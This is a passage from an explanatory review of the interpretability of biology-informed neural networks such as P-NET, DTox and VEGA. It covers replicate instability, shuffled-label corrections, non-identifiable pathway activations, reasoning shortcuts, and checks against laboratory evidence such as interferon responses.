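P-NET's published importance scores came from a single training run, whose starting weights depended on random seeds fixed in the code. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data with different seeds. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the original's importance scores to theirs.

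P-NET did fairly well on this test. Many units kept similar scores, although a significant number did not. In each of the two deepest pathway layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the replicates. That matters to a laboratory that can follow up only one pathway, but it would not change the general conclusions.

DTox, a pathway network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic, did much worse. Across its replicates, the correlation between two networks' scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. These are the extremes among more than a thousand pairs, so a typical pair would disagree less. Still, at −0.98 the units that score highest in one network score lowest in the other, and a user who trains DTox once cannot know which of the two they have.

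Few developers had checked for this. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 other biology-based models and found that only BIOS's developers had trained their model in replicates. Only DTox's developers had compared its explanations with those of networks trained on shuffled labels. The documentation of the BINN package, InfectionMedicineProteomics' *Robustness*, now advises users to train and explain several models and compare the results.

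### Data with the biology removed

Replicates can agree on a score that has nothing to do with the disease. Fortelny and Bock showed how this can happen in a simulated network where unit A was connected to two units in the layer below and unit B to eight. They trained it on control inputs that all predicted the outcome equally well. B still scored higher than A because it collected signal from more genes.

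Real pathway maps also have hubs, so the same bias should appear there. Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked for it in P-NET by training 51 networks on each of two kinds of control data.

To create perfectly predictive inputs, the researchers changed the patients' records so that every gene was mutated and amplified in metastatic tumours and normal in primary ones. Any single gene was then enough to tell the two kinds of tumour apart. Since all genes were equally informative, differences between the units' scores could come only from the network's structure and the way it trained.

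To shuffle the outcome labels, the researchers kept the real tumour data but assigned "primary" and "metastatic" to patients at random. The network can still memorise accidental patterns in its training examples, but nothing it learns should help it classify new patients.

| Training data | AUC on new patients | What can shape the scores | Correlation with original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly predictive inputs | Close to 1 | Wiring, when prediction is easy | 0.25 |
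| Shuffled outcome labels | Close to 0.5 | Wiring and the real inputs' own patterns, when prediction fails | 0.48 |

Under both controls, some units consistently scored much higher than others across replicates. The shuffled-label scores share about 23% of their variation with the original scores (the square of their correlation), which is a lot for networks that have learned nothing about metastasis. Most of the variation is still unaccounted for, however, and P-NET's highest-scoring units scored far higher on real data than on perfectly predictive inputs. Many lower-ranked units scored no higher on real data than on those inputs.

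A unit's score rose with its reachability and its betweenness, with both the original and the shuffled labels. Reachability counts the units and inputs that have a route to the unit, and betweenness reflects how many of the shortest routes between other units pass through it. P-NET's designers had expected a problem with hubs and already adjusted the scores for the number of direct connections. This did not remove the bias, because the bias depends on whole routes through the network, and a unit with few direct connections can still lie on many routes.

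Shuffled labels may expose the effect of mutation frequency as well as that of wiring. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) took real prostate cancer mutation data, divided the patients into two groups at random, and altered how often one gene was mutated in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the group better than chance, it ranked that gene first. When the gene was mutated equally often in both groups, and so could not help predict the group, P-NET still ranked it higher the more often it was mutated. Shuffling the labels preserves differences in mutation frequency between genes, while using perfectly predictive inputs removes them. This may be one reason the shuffled-label scores resemble the original ones more closely.

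Miller and colleagues warn that a gene's rank means little when the network predicts no better than chance. Yet they report that when P-NET used only inherited variants, it predicted poorly and ranked BRCA2 first. That ranking is plausible because BRCA2 has a known role in prostate cancer, but a shuffled-label control would show whether the gene ranks first even when the outcome is random.

For the P-NET control, Esser-Skala and Fortelny's methods describe randomly relabelling the patients once, not separately for each replicate. If all 51 networks were trained on the same shuffled labels, they could agree partly because of accidental patterns in that shuffle. Reshuffling the labels for every replicate would rule this out without adding training time.

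### Subtracting the control score

Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct a unit's importance by subtracting its score under shuffled labels from its score under the real ones, using averages over the replicates:

corrected score = average score with real labels − average score with shuffled labels

Before subtracting, they put the scores on a common scale by quantile normalisation. This replaces the highest score in each set with the average of the highest scores across the sets, the second-highest with the average of the second-highest, and so on.

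Suppose a network has four pathway units, and that we have already averaged their scores over the replicates:

| Unit | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Real, rescaled | Shuffled, rescaled | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| DNA repair | 8 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Cell death | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | −3 |
| Cell cycle | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

The highest scores in the two sets are 9 and 6, so both become their average, 7.5. The second-highest are 8 and 3, so both become 5.5. Signalling has the highest original score, but it also ranks first when the labels are random, so its corrected score is zero. DNA repair ranks second with real labels and last with random ones, so it has the highest corrected score.

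In the example, cell death scores 3 under both sets of labels. Plain subtraction would give it zero, but it gets −3 after rescaling because DNA repair has overtaken it. Rescaling gives both sets the same list of values, so the corrected scores must add up to zero, and some must be negative whenever others are positive. A unit with a negative score ranks lower than it does with random labels, but it may still make a real contribution. Signalling already ranks first under the control, so no increase in its original score could make its corrected score positive.

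This happened in Fortelny and Bock's T cell network, which they corrected using perfectly predictive control inputs. The unit for the T cell receptor, at the top of the network, received the highest possible score from both the real data and the control inputs. The correction therefore left it out of the list of important regulators, even though the network's task was to detect whether that receptor had been stimulated.

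In P-NET, Esser-Skala and Fortelny focused on the units named after genes. The androgen receptor gene, AR, kept a large positive score after correction, which fits the well-documented role of androgen signalling in prostate cancer. TP53, which is involved in many processes and is known to distort analyses of gene networks, went from a high score to a negative one. They attribute its original score to network bias. The high score could come from the routes leading out of TP53 or from how often tumours carry mutations in it, but not from extra inputs, because every gene unit in P-NET has the same three (mutation, amplification and deletion). As with the T cell receptor, a low corrected score does not show that TP53 is irrelevant to metastasis.

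They also trained P-NET to predict metastasis separately in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, using between 717 and 1,668 patients for each. The original scores were suspiciously similar, with correlations between cancers of 0.55 to 0.83. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. We would expect this drop if the wiring had been causing much of the similarity. But subtracting one noisy estimate from another also lowers correlations, even when there is no bias to remove. Splitting the patients with one cancer into halves and correcting each half separately would help distinguish the two explanations. If the correction isolates something specific to that cancer, the halves should still agree.

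Fortelny and Bock have separate evidence that correction matters. They shuffled their T cell network's connections and found that its top-scoring units were about as rich in known T cell regulators as those of the real network. This held even when they trained the shuffled networks on the artificial control inputs, which contain no information about T cells. Some of the original connections had survived the shuffling, and well-studied proteins probably have more recorded connections, which would raise their scores on any data. The real network ranked among the best at picking out known regulators only after correction.

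Subtraction does not show how large a corrected score could arise by chance. Kraljevic (2025), in *A Permutation-Based Approach Applied to Biologically Informed Neural Networks*, tried to estimate this for networks that distinguish two types of lung cancer. Kraljevic grouped genes whose activity rises and falls together into clusters, trained one network for each cluster, and trained 250 more networks on differently scrambled labels. For every unit, Kraljevic then fitted a curve to the 250 scrambled-label scores and calculated what share of it lay above the real score. A small share means that random labels seldom produce a score that high.

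Kraljevic then compared the results with a standard pathway analysis, which tests whether a pathway contains more altered genes than expected by chance. With the clusters pooled, the new measure identified the pathways that the standard analysis found significant better than the original scores did, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with about 0.6. But false positives outnumbered true ones at every cutoff, and the best single cluster did slightly worse with the new measure (0.71) than with the original scores (0.74). Pooling may explain why the new measure did better only on the combined clusters. When a pathway appeared in several clusters, Kraljevic kept its smallest value, so broad pathways such as "cytoplasm" and "catalytic activity", which both reached the top 25, had more chances to look significant.

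### Adding connections that should not be there

Another way to test a network is to put known errors into its wiring and see whether training removes them. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, using LEMBAS, a network that simulates how signals travel between proteins inside a cell. They used two sets of measurements from immune cells called macrophages and one synthetic data set, and for each they tried three strengths of a penalty on large weights. In each of the nine conditions they trained 50 models, each with 100 random connections added.

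The measure is roughly the average size of the false connections' weights divided by that of the real ones. Zero means training has removed the false connections completely, and 1 means the two kinds of connection have weights of about the same average size. The result was below 1 in seven of the nine conditions, and lowest on the synthetic data, where the map was correct by construction.

Both exceptions came from the larger macrophage data set, under the low and medium penalties. The medium penalty gave the best predictions on that data, so a developer tuning the network for accuracy would have chosen a setting at which training did not single out the false connections. On the synthetic data, models that suppressed false connections more strongly tended to recover the true weights better, but the correlation was only −0.379. Nordenstorm and colleagues call the test necessary but insufficient.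 A network could pass it while also suppressing many real connections, and the test provides little information about any individual unit.

### What a stable, corrected score leaves open

All these checks are about how much a unit or connection contributes. A unit can contribute reliably even if its activation doesn't follow the state of its pathway. When the three-gene network shows DNA repair as raised, its mirror image shows it as lowered, but an importance score based on contributions would be the same in both. Fifty replicates could therefore all give DNA repair the same high importance score while half showed it raised and half lowered in the same tumour.

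Avelar and colleagues had to correct such reversals before averaging pathway activations across replicates, because opposite activations would cancel out. They took one network as the reference and, for each pathway, flipped the sign of any replicate's activations that correlated negatively with the reference's. This gives the average a consistent direction, but that direction depends on which network they happened to choose as the reference.

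A high corrected score can also come from a single gene. If a pathway unit in P-NET depended on only one of its genes, AR, it could score high in every replicate with real labels and much lower with shuffled ones, because AR is informative about metastasis. The unit would get the same corrected score under the name of any pathway that includes AR, regardless of the activity of the pathway's other genes.

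## Networks whose correct internal values are known

To check whether a pathway unit's activation is right, a researcher needs the right value to compare it with. The patient records used to train P-NET contain no such value for DNA repair or any other pathway, but simulated patients can have one. The researcher builds a network, the teacher, chooses all its weights, and uses it to generate an outcome from each simulated patient's inputs. The researcher then trains a second network, the student, on those inputs and outcomes, and checks its weights and activations against the teacher's, which are the correct values.

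*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* tests pathway networks by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher whose internal values are known. The test conditions are more favorable than those of any real study. The data contain no noise, and the student has the same model class and sparse wiring as the teacher, so measurement errors and mistakes in the pathway database cannot explain a failure. The study found that a student could reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly and still get both the gene-to-pathway weights and the pathway activations wrong. This happened when the task was to classify patients, predict a quantity or predict survival, and also with different biological maps and numbers of layers.

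Longer training would not help such a student, because its predictions have no errors to correct. The network lacks identifiability, which means that other sets of internal values would fit the data and the training goal equally well. According to the study, real biology is a harder case than the simulation, because a cell, unlike the teacher, is not a network of the same form as the student.

The result proves that a pathway network with perfect predictions can have the wrong activations. We can't use it to determine how wrong P-NET's activations are, because their correct values are unknown.

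### Three changes that leave the predictions alone

The three-gene network shows where the freedom comes from. Its DNA repair unit reads genes A and B, and its cell death unit reads B and C. Suppose for now that both units are linear, meaning that they pass on their weighted sums unchanged, and that the output simply adds the two. If A and C each have an effect of 0.5, the score is

score = 0.5A + (w₁ + w₂)B + 0.5C

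Here w₁ is the weight from B into DNA repair and w₂ is the weight from B into cell death. The outcomes determine only their sum. If the total effect of B is 1.0, the weights could be 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, or 3 and −2. In a tumour where only B is mutated, the DNA repair unit would have an activation of 0.9, 0.1 or 3, but the prediction would be the same in all three cases.

The network's predictions also don't determine a unit's scale. If we multiply the DNA repair unit's bias and incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large but the prediction stays the same. So a reader who sees 0.3 for DNA repair and 0.4 for cell death cannot conclude that cell death is the more active process. Multiplying and dividing by −1 instead gives the sign flip that produced the mirror-image network in the first section.

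How much of this freedom remains in a nonlinear network depends on the function each unit applies. Two common choices are tanh, which P-NET uses, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| Change | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale a unit | Exact | Exact, for positive factors | Nearly exact when values are small |
| Flip a unit's sign | Exact | Not possible in general | Exact |
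| Move a shared gene's effect to another unit | Exact | Exact while both units stay positive | Nearly exact when values are small, and sometimes exact with yes-or-no inputs |

The logistic function behaves like tanh, provided the next layer's bias can absorb a constant.

The match can be very close. For example, the tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997. If we double the input and halve the result, we get 0.0987, a difference of 1%, which would be hard to detect in data from a thousand patients.

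Mutation data leave more room than the curve alone would suggest, because a gene is either mutated or not and the network never has to handle anything in between. Here are two tanh networks whose outputs again just add the two units:

| | From A | From B | From C | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, DNA repair | 0.66 | 1.07 | none | −0.87 |
| Network 1, cell death | none | 0.11 | 0.51 | −0.31 |
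| Network 2, DNA repair | 0.51 | 0.11 | none | −0.31 |
| Network 2, cell death | none | 1.07 | 0.66 | −0.87 |

Apart from rounding, both networks give each of the eight possible tumours a score of −1 + 0.5A + 1.0B + 0.5C. For a tumour with only B mutated, network 1 has DNA repair at 0.2 and cell death at −0.2, while network 2 has DNA repair at −0.2 and cell death at 0.2. Both networks fit the formula because each bias is minus half the sum of its unit's two weights. This centres the unit's four possible inputs on zero, so the bends in the curve cancel.

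This freedom exists in general, not just for these convenient weights. The network has nine adjustable numbers (four weights into the pathway units, two weights out of them and three biases), but its predictions for all eight tumours depend on only six quantities: a baseline, one effect for each gene, and the interactions of A with B and B with C. Different weights and biases can therefore usually produce the same predictions, however many patients the data set contains.

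Intermediate inputs would separate the two networks. If B could be 0.5 while A is 1 and C is 0, network 1 would give 0.07 and network 2 would give −0.07. Gene expression does take intermediate values, so expression data should in principle narrow the choice. Researchers use such inputs when they try to reconstruct a hidden network's weights by querying it. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) cites a result that if a student network agrees with its teacher on every input, its units have the same weights as the teacher's, apart from various symmetries. But those researchers can choose any input to send the teacher, while a hospital has data only from its own patients' tumours.

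Those tumours may be too few and too similar. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, P-NET's performance was limited by small samples, weak signals and, above all, extreme feature sparsity, in which nearly every input is zero because few patients carry any given mutation. If no patient has mutations in both B and C, no example shows how the cell death unit should respond to the pair. P-NET also used linear signal more readily than nonlinear signal. That probably makes the problem worse, because in a linear network any split of a shared gene's effect between units fits the data equally well, and only nonlinear signal can reveal the correct split.

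When the same team added inherited variants to the tumour mutations in P-NET's input, they judged its ranking of genes to be better. They may be right, but its predictions did not improve, so the evidence for a better ranking has to come from outside the network.

The training method can favour a particular split even when that split is wrong. Many developers penalise the sum of squared weights. If B's total effect is 1.0, that sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 for an even split. If the outgoing weights stay at 1, every retrained copy will lean towards the even split, much as dropout evened out the scores of interchangeable units in Fortelny and Bock's simulations. The copies would then agree closely, but if the teacher's split was 0.9 and 0.1, they would all be wrong in the same way. So variation between replicate networks, such as Esser-Skala and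 Fortelny found, is a warning sign, but its absence does not show that the activations are correct.

The mask does limit which units are interchangeable. In an unmasked network, any two units in a layer can be swapped, along with all their connections, without changing the output. In a pathway network, this is possible only if the database gives both units the same connections.

### Extra outputs on hidden layers

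The small predictors on P-NET's hidden layers are trained to predict the final outcome, not the state of a pathway, so they don't give the units something definite to represent. The same is true of DCell, a network that predicts how well yeast grows after certain genes have been deleted, which has a separate predictor for each of its Gene Ontology terms.

A predictor attached to a unit with activation h computes something like uh + d, where training chooses both u and d. If h changes sign, u can change sign too, and if h becomes ten times larger, u can shrink to a tenth. The extra loss stays the same, so it doesn't determine the sign or scale of h.

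In the linear example, a predictor that reads the whole layer, as P-NET's do, can weight the units just as the final output does, so it allows every split of gene B that the final output allows. A predictor that reads only one unit does restrict the split, but it can push the student away from the teacher's split. Suppose the teacher's cell death unit computes 0.1B + 0.5C, so that C counts five times as much as B. The student's cell death unit must predict the outcome by itself. If mutations in the three genes occur independently, the best prediction from B and C weights them by their total effects on the outcome, which are 1.0 and 0.5. The extra loss therefore pulls the student towards a unit in which B counts twice as much as C.

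This also affects how much we can learn from a unit whose value differs between outcomes. Lin and Lichtarge argue that the units of BioVNN simulate the states of their pathways. In one test, they compare cell lines that depend on the gene ITGAV with lines that do not, and look for differences in the units for pathways containing ITGAV. But they trained BioVNN to predict dependency, so such differences could appear even if the units do not follow the states of their pathways.

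### What would fix the values

Labels for some of the units would supply the missing information. Suppose a laboratory measured DNA repair in some of the tumours and the student had to match those measurements. Gene B's share in the DNA repair unit would settle at 0.9, and because the total is 1.0, its share in the cell death unit would have to be 0.1, even without measurements of cell death. But in a linear network, a gene in eight pathways, about the average in PathDNN's map, needs labels on seven of them before the last share can be found by subtraction.

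The concept labels used in training must also be correct, because training fits a unit to wrong labels just as firmly as to correct ones. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three types of concept bottleneck model on three data sets, with concept labels from vision-language models. Depending on the task, these labels could differ noticeably from human annotators' labels, and in many cases the models still predicted the right answer from poor concepts.

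Sign constraints are easier to impose. Suppose a designer knows that a mutation in B raises the activity of both pathways. Forcing B's weight into DNA repair to be positive rules out a copy of the network in which that unit's sign is reversed. Also forcing B's other weight to be positive rules out splits such as 3 and −2, but still allows 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and every split between them. A mutation can disable one gene and make another overactive, so sign constraints also require knowledge that a mask of 0s and 1s does not contain.

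Researchers can set the scale by convention, for instance by dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation. This makes copies of the network easier to compare, but an activation of 1 means only that the unit is one standard deviation above zero, not a measured amount of DNA repair.

Measured perturbations would test the split directly. A drug that shut down only DNA repair should lower the linear network's score for a tumour with only B mutated by 0.9 if B acts mainly through DNA repair, and by 0.1 if B acts mainly through cell death. Few drugs are that precise, and nobody can observe the same patient's cancer both with and without the drug, so experiments on cell lines are more practical. Neuroscientists can intervene more precisely with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen brain cells on or off. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*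 compares biologically constrained models with generic ones on perturbations absent from the training data. This kind of test is more informative than another set of ordinary recordings because a model with the right outputs and the wrong internal mechanism can fail it.

### Swapped concepts that still give the right answer

Pathway networks have this freedom partly because training also determines how the later layers use each unit. Setting that use in advance does not solve the problem. In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network predicts a list of concepts, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. Developers usually train such a model on the answers alone, and the model can reach accurate answers through concepts that do not have their intended meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "reasoning shortcut".

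Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. One network has learned the two concepts correctly and another has swapped them:

| Scene | Correct units (pedestrian, red light) | Swapped units (pedestrian, red light) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Go |
| Pedestrian only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Stop |
| Red light only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Stop |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Stop |

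The two networks act identically even though the rule is correct, the data are free of errors and every possible scene appears. When the swapped network stops for a pedestrian, its explanation wrongly names a red light. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concept units with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. With the swapped units, it would drive on when people are in the road.

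The general condition is short. Let f* be the correct mapping from images to concepts, f the learned one and β the fixed rule. Training on answers can at best achieve

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every image x

If β gives a different answer for each combination of concepts, f must equal f*. If two combinations share an answer, f can output either one without changing the answer. For the car, three combinations share the answer "stop". Each of the three scenes that require stopping can therefore map to any of these combinations, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings with perfect answers, only one of which is the intended mapping.

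We can also use this small example to count what different remedies achieve. One remedy is reconstruction, which requires the model to recover the input from its concepts. If the model has only the concepts to work from, it must give different scenes different combinations of concepts. Another remedy is to train the model on a second task that uses the same concepts, such as the ambulance rule, under which only a pedestrian requires a stop during an emergency.

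| What the model has to satisfy | Mappings that remain |
|---|---|
| Stop rule | 27 |
| Stop rule and reconstruction | 6 |
| Stop rule and ambulance rule | 4 |
| Both rules and reconstruction | 2 |
| Correct labels for both concepts | 1 |

Reconstruction alone does not exclude the swap, because swapped concepts contain as much information as correct ones. The ambulance rule excludes it by adding a situation in which the action depends only on pedestrians, so the pedestrian unit is right in all four mappings that fit both rules. The red light unit can still be wrong in scenes that contain a pedestrian, because the light does not affect the outcome of either rule there. For any named unit, this suggests collecting outcomes that depend only on its concept.

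*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding effective remedies that don't require expensive labelling remains an open problem.

In some tasks, ordinary data are enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose a model reads handwritten digits one at a time but trains only on their sums. From 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it could learn to read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, or to swap 2 and 3, and still get both sums right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. Here 4 and 5 never appear in a sum with 2 or 3, so each pair can swap independently. Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 fixes the reading of 4 and therefore of 5, and 3 + 4 = 7 then fixes 3 and 2. Extra driving scenes could not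 do the same for the car, because its rule treats the two concepts alike in every scene.

The digit model has the advantage of a fixed addition rule, whereas concept bottleneck models and pathway networks also learn their final step. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without concept labels, such a model can learn unintended concepts and an unintended rule whose errors cancel out on the training data. In its example, the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A model can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but when an even digit comes before an odd one, the result is −1, which is wrong.

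Bortolotti and colleagues also set two conditions for success. The learned concepts must match the true ones apart from their order and a reversible change to each, and the final step must undo those changes before applying the correct rule. A unit that is high when its concept is absent therefore passes, provided the final step corrects for the reversal. That is reasonable in their setting, where the units have no names until someone matches them to annotations after training. A pathway unit, however, is named before training. If its sign is reversed, the network may work perfectly, but a doctor who reads the unit will get the patient's condition backwards.

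### Many explanations for one trained network

Even within a single network whose weights are known and fixed, several accounts of what the units do may fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) investigates this in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithm a trained network is running.

Researchers tested two strategies for explaining what a network computes, using a tiny network for XOR, a function whose answer is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first strategy looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and then works out what the circuit computes. The second starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network where changing the activations has the effects that the algorithm predicts. In this network, which was small enough to search exhaustively,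 the first strategy found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. The second found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network.

The sign problem is again part of the reason. Suppose a unit with inputs A and B is high when at least one of them is 1, and low otherwise. The unit computes "A or B" if we read a high value as "true", and "neither A nor B" if we read a low value as "true". Either reading works as long as we change our description of the unit that receives its output to match.

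Missing information can't explain the ambiguity in the XOR network, which was small enough that the researchers knew every weight and could test every input. However, the network has no human concepts to recover, and a network with thousands of units would not necessarily have as many perfect explanations.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If several explanations all predict the network's behaviour and the effects of changing it, a user may not need to choose between them. They also point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence before an explanation is accepted. Keeping several explanations works as long as they all correctly predict the behaviour in question. The car's two sets of units were interchangeable in this sense under the original rule, but not after the rule changed for the ambulance.

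## Comparing pathway units with laboratory findings

The simulations with a known teacher showed that pathway activations can be wrong, but they did not show that this is usual in real networks. The best argument for trusting a real network's units is that some of them agree with laboratory findings the network was never given. If the activation of a unit named after the interferon response rises in cells treated with interferon, and training never used the treatment as a target, the agreement seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

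How much this agreement supports the name depends on how likely it would have been if the name were wrong. Sometimes the training procedure or the list of input genes makes agreement almost certain.

### Differences in the expected pathways

BioVNN predicts whether a cancer cell line needs a given gene. It represents each of its 1,425 pathways by a group of at least ten hidden units, and Lin and Lichtarge call the activations of a group the pathway's state. They tested these states in three ways.

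Lin and Lichtarge first took the gene ITGAV, a potential drug target that belongs to 27 of the pathways, and compared cell lines that need it with lines that do not. The states of 26 of the 27 pathways differed significantly between the two groups. The groups differed less in the other 1,398 pathways. The same pattern appeared for 396 (74%) of the 533 genes that belong to at least six pathways. They also compared a glioma line that BioVNN predicted to need ITGAV with a Burkitt lymphoma line that it predicted not to, and the states of the ITGAV pathways looked distinct. A comparison with further cell lines pointed mostly to immune pathways, and they suggest that these may play a key role in whether a cancer needs ITGAV.

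BioVNN's design largely guarantees the result of the second test, even though that test looks the most convincing because it applies one rule to hundreds of genes and also predicts where differences should be small. For a prediction about ITGAV, the network's input filter keeps only genes that share a pathway with ITGAV. A pathway containing none of those genes receives the same input for every cell line, so its state cannot differ between lines. Each pathway is also trained to predict by itself whether the cell needs the gene. The ITGAV pathways therefore receive the relevant data and learn to separate the two groups of lines, while most other pathways receive little or no data that could separate them.

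A network with shuffled pathways would probably pass too, as long as the filter followed the shuffled map. Running the second test on the shuffled network that Lin and Lichtarge already trained would show how much of the 74% comes from the design.

The other two tests also have problems. Reactome's pathways are nested, and BioVNN computes a parent's state from its children's, so the 26 differences are not independent confirmations. One of the two cell lines is from a Burkitt lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, and the other is from a glioma, which starts in the brain. Their immune genes would differ even if those genes had nothing to do with ITGAV.

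Another analysis used facts that were in neither the wiring nor the training data. Reactome records which genes take part in the same reaction, a closer relationship than sharing a pathway. Lin and Lichtarge expected BioVNN to give more weight to a gene's reaction partners than to other genes in the same pathway. It did so significantly in 132 of 1,618 gene–pathway pairs, or 8%. At their significance threshold, only about 13 of the 132 should be false positives, so the effect is probably real but uncommon. The filter may cause some of the effect, because it selects genes from the smallest pathways first, and reaction partners are more likely to share a small pathway. The result also concerns the importance of input genes and does not show whether a pathway's state is right.

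### Blood cells treated with interferon

Pathway autoencoders provide a better test, because they are not trained to predict an outcome. An autoencoder's encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the input from that list. *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity* (Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes an autoencoder that compresses each cell's gene expression into one number for each of 674 Reactome gene sets, plus a few unnamed units.

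VEGA masks only its decoder. The interferon unit can therefore help to reconstruct only the genes in its set, but its own value may depend on all of the roughly 7,000 genes that the encoder receives. The decoder's weights cannot be negative, so a higher value always means higher predicted expression of the unit's genes, whereas this direction was undetermined in the three-gene network.

The team trained VEGA on 18,868 blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β. The unit for interferon-α/β signalling separated treated from untreated cells. They also trained a version without the treated CD4 T cells, then ran those cells through it. Its interferon unit gave those cells values similar to the full model's.

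Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023) built a similar network, expiMap, in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*. They trained it on 32,484 cells from healthy people, then added 13,576 cells from eight patients with lupus, some treated with interferon-β. They ranked the units by how much each differed between treated and untreated cells, and interferon pathways came first. When they removed the five highest-ranked gene sets and retrained expiMap, it mixed up treated and untreated cells, so the remaining named units could not fully replace the removed ones.

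Both teams used the same published experiment on lupus patients' cells, so their results are less independent than they look. Interferon-β also changes gene expression so strongly that much simpler methods detect it. Seninge and colleagues also found the interferon response with a standard enrichment analysis, which ranks genes by how much they change and checks whether a set's genes cluster near the top. *ORBIT* describes a tool that, without any pathway network, recovered antiviral biology from a list of 150 genes more active in treated cells. *DrivAER* reports that an ordinary autoencoder, run separately on the genes of each set, also identified an interferon response.

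VEGA's unit for tryptophan catabolism, the breakdown of one amino acid, was more active in treated innate immune cells, as expected from earlier research. The enrichment analysis missed this change. This finding is better evidence for VEGA than the interferon result, but it concerns only one pathway, which the team picked out of 674.

Another expiMap experiment shows that a unit can detect interferon without the right gene list. Lotfollahi and colleagues removed the general interferon gene sets and added three units with no assigned genes, one of which learned to distinguish treated from untreated cells. The encoder receives every gene, so a unit wired to random genes might also learn to detect the treatment if a few of those genes respond to interferon. Neither the VEGA result nor the expiMap result rules this out.

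Even a correctly labelled expiMap unit can include genes from outside the pathway it is named after, because the network can add genes that help with reconstruction. The unit for B-cell receptor signalling ended up with 84 active genes, 66 of them from the named set. Nine of the added genes were known B-cell markers, so the unit detects B cells better but measures receptor signalling less exactly.

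Seninge and colleagues made one comparison between a unit and a gene outside its set. In cells from lab-grown brain tissue, their unit for cell division correlated well with MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells (R² = 0.64). The mask does not link MKI67 to that unit, but the encoder may have received MKI67 as an input. Genes involved in cell division also tend to rise together, so an average of the genes in the set would probably correlate with MKI67 too.

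Choosing genes after seeing the result makes agreement even easier. *Biologically informed variational autoencoders allow predictive modeling of genetic and drug-induced perturbations* uses the same interferon experiment to test a network called OntoVAE. The researchers raised the activity of genes in the model, ranked them by the effect, and kept 717 high-ranking genes whose activity was already known to rise in treated cells. They then tested whether raising all 717 together made untreated cells resemble treated ones. Because the researchers used data from the real treatment to choose the genes, success would be less surprising than if they had relied on the network alone.

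### How much the gene list guarantees

Networks such as P-NET apply the mask on the way in, so an interferon unit can respond only to measurements of its own genes. This is a real guarantee, and it can make an interferon test easy to pass. Suppose that 50 genes feed the unit, that treatment raises each by one standard deviation, and that any two of them have a correlation of 0.1 within each group of cells. With weights wᵢ, the distance between treated and untreated cells, measured in standard deviations of the unit's weighted sum, is

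d = |Σwᵢ| / √(0.9 Σwᵢ² + 0.1 (Σwᵢ)²)

| Weights on the 50 genes | Distance d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All equal (a plain average) | 2.9 | 0.98 |
| Half at 1, half at 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| 29 at 1, 21 at −1 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| One gene at 1, the rest at 0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| All equal, but only 5 of the 50 genes respond | 0.3 | 0.58 |

(The AUC column assumes bell-shaped values. Applying tanh afterwards would not change it, because tanh preserves the order of the cells.)

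A plain average of the genes separates the cells almost perfectly without any training, and so does almost any set of positive weights. The last row simulates a randomly chosen gene list, which separates them poorly. A response to interferon in a unit of this kind is therefore good evidence that the database lists the right genes, but poor evidence that training gave the unit the right value.

To show that the network adds something, researchers need to compare the unit with the average of its member genes. Seninge and colleagues come close, reporting that VEGA's trained decoder captured the biological signal in the data better than simpler pathway transformations did.

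Even a perfect summary of the interferon genes is not a measurement of interferon, because cells also switch on many of these genes when they detect a virus directly. A unit that receives only the genes' expression can't distinguish interferon from direct virus detection if both produce the same pattern.

### Drug combinations and other experiments

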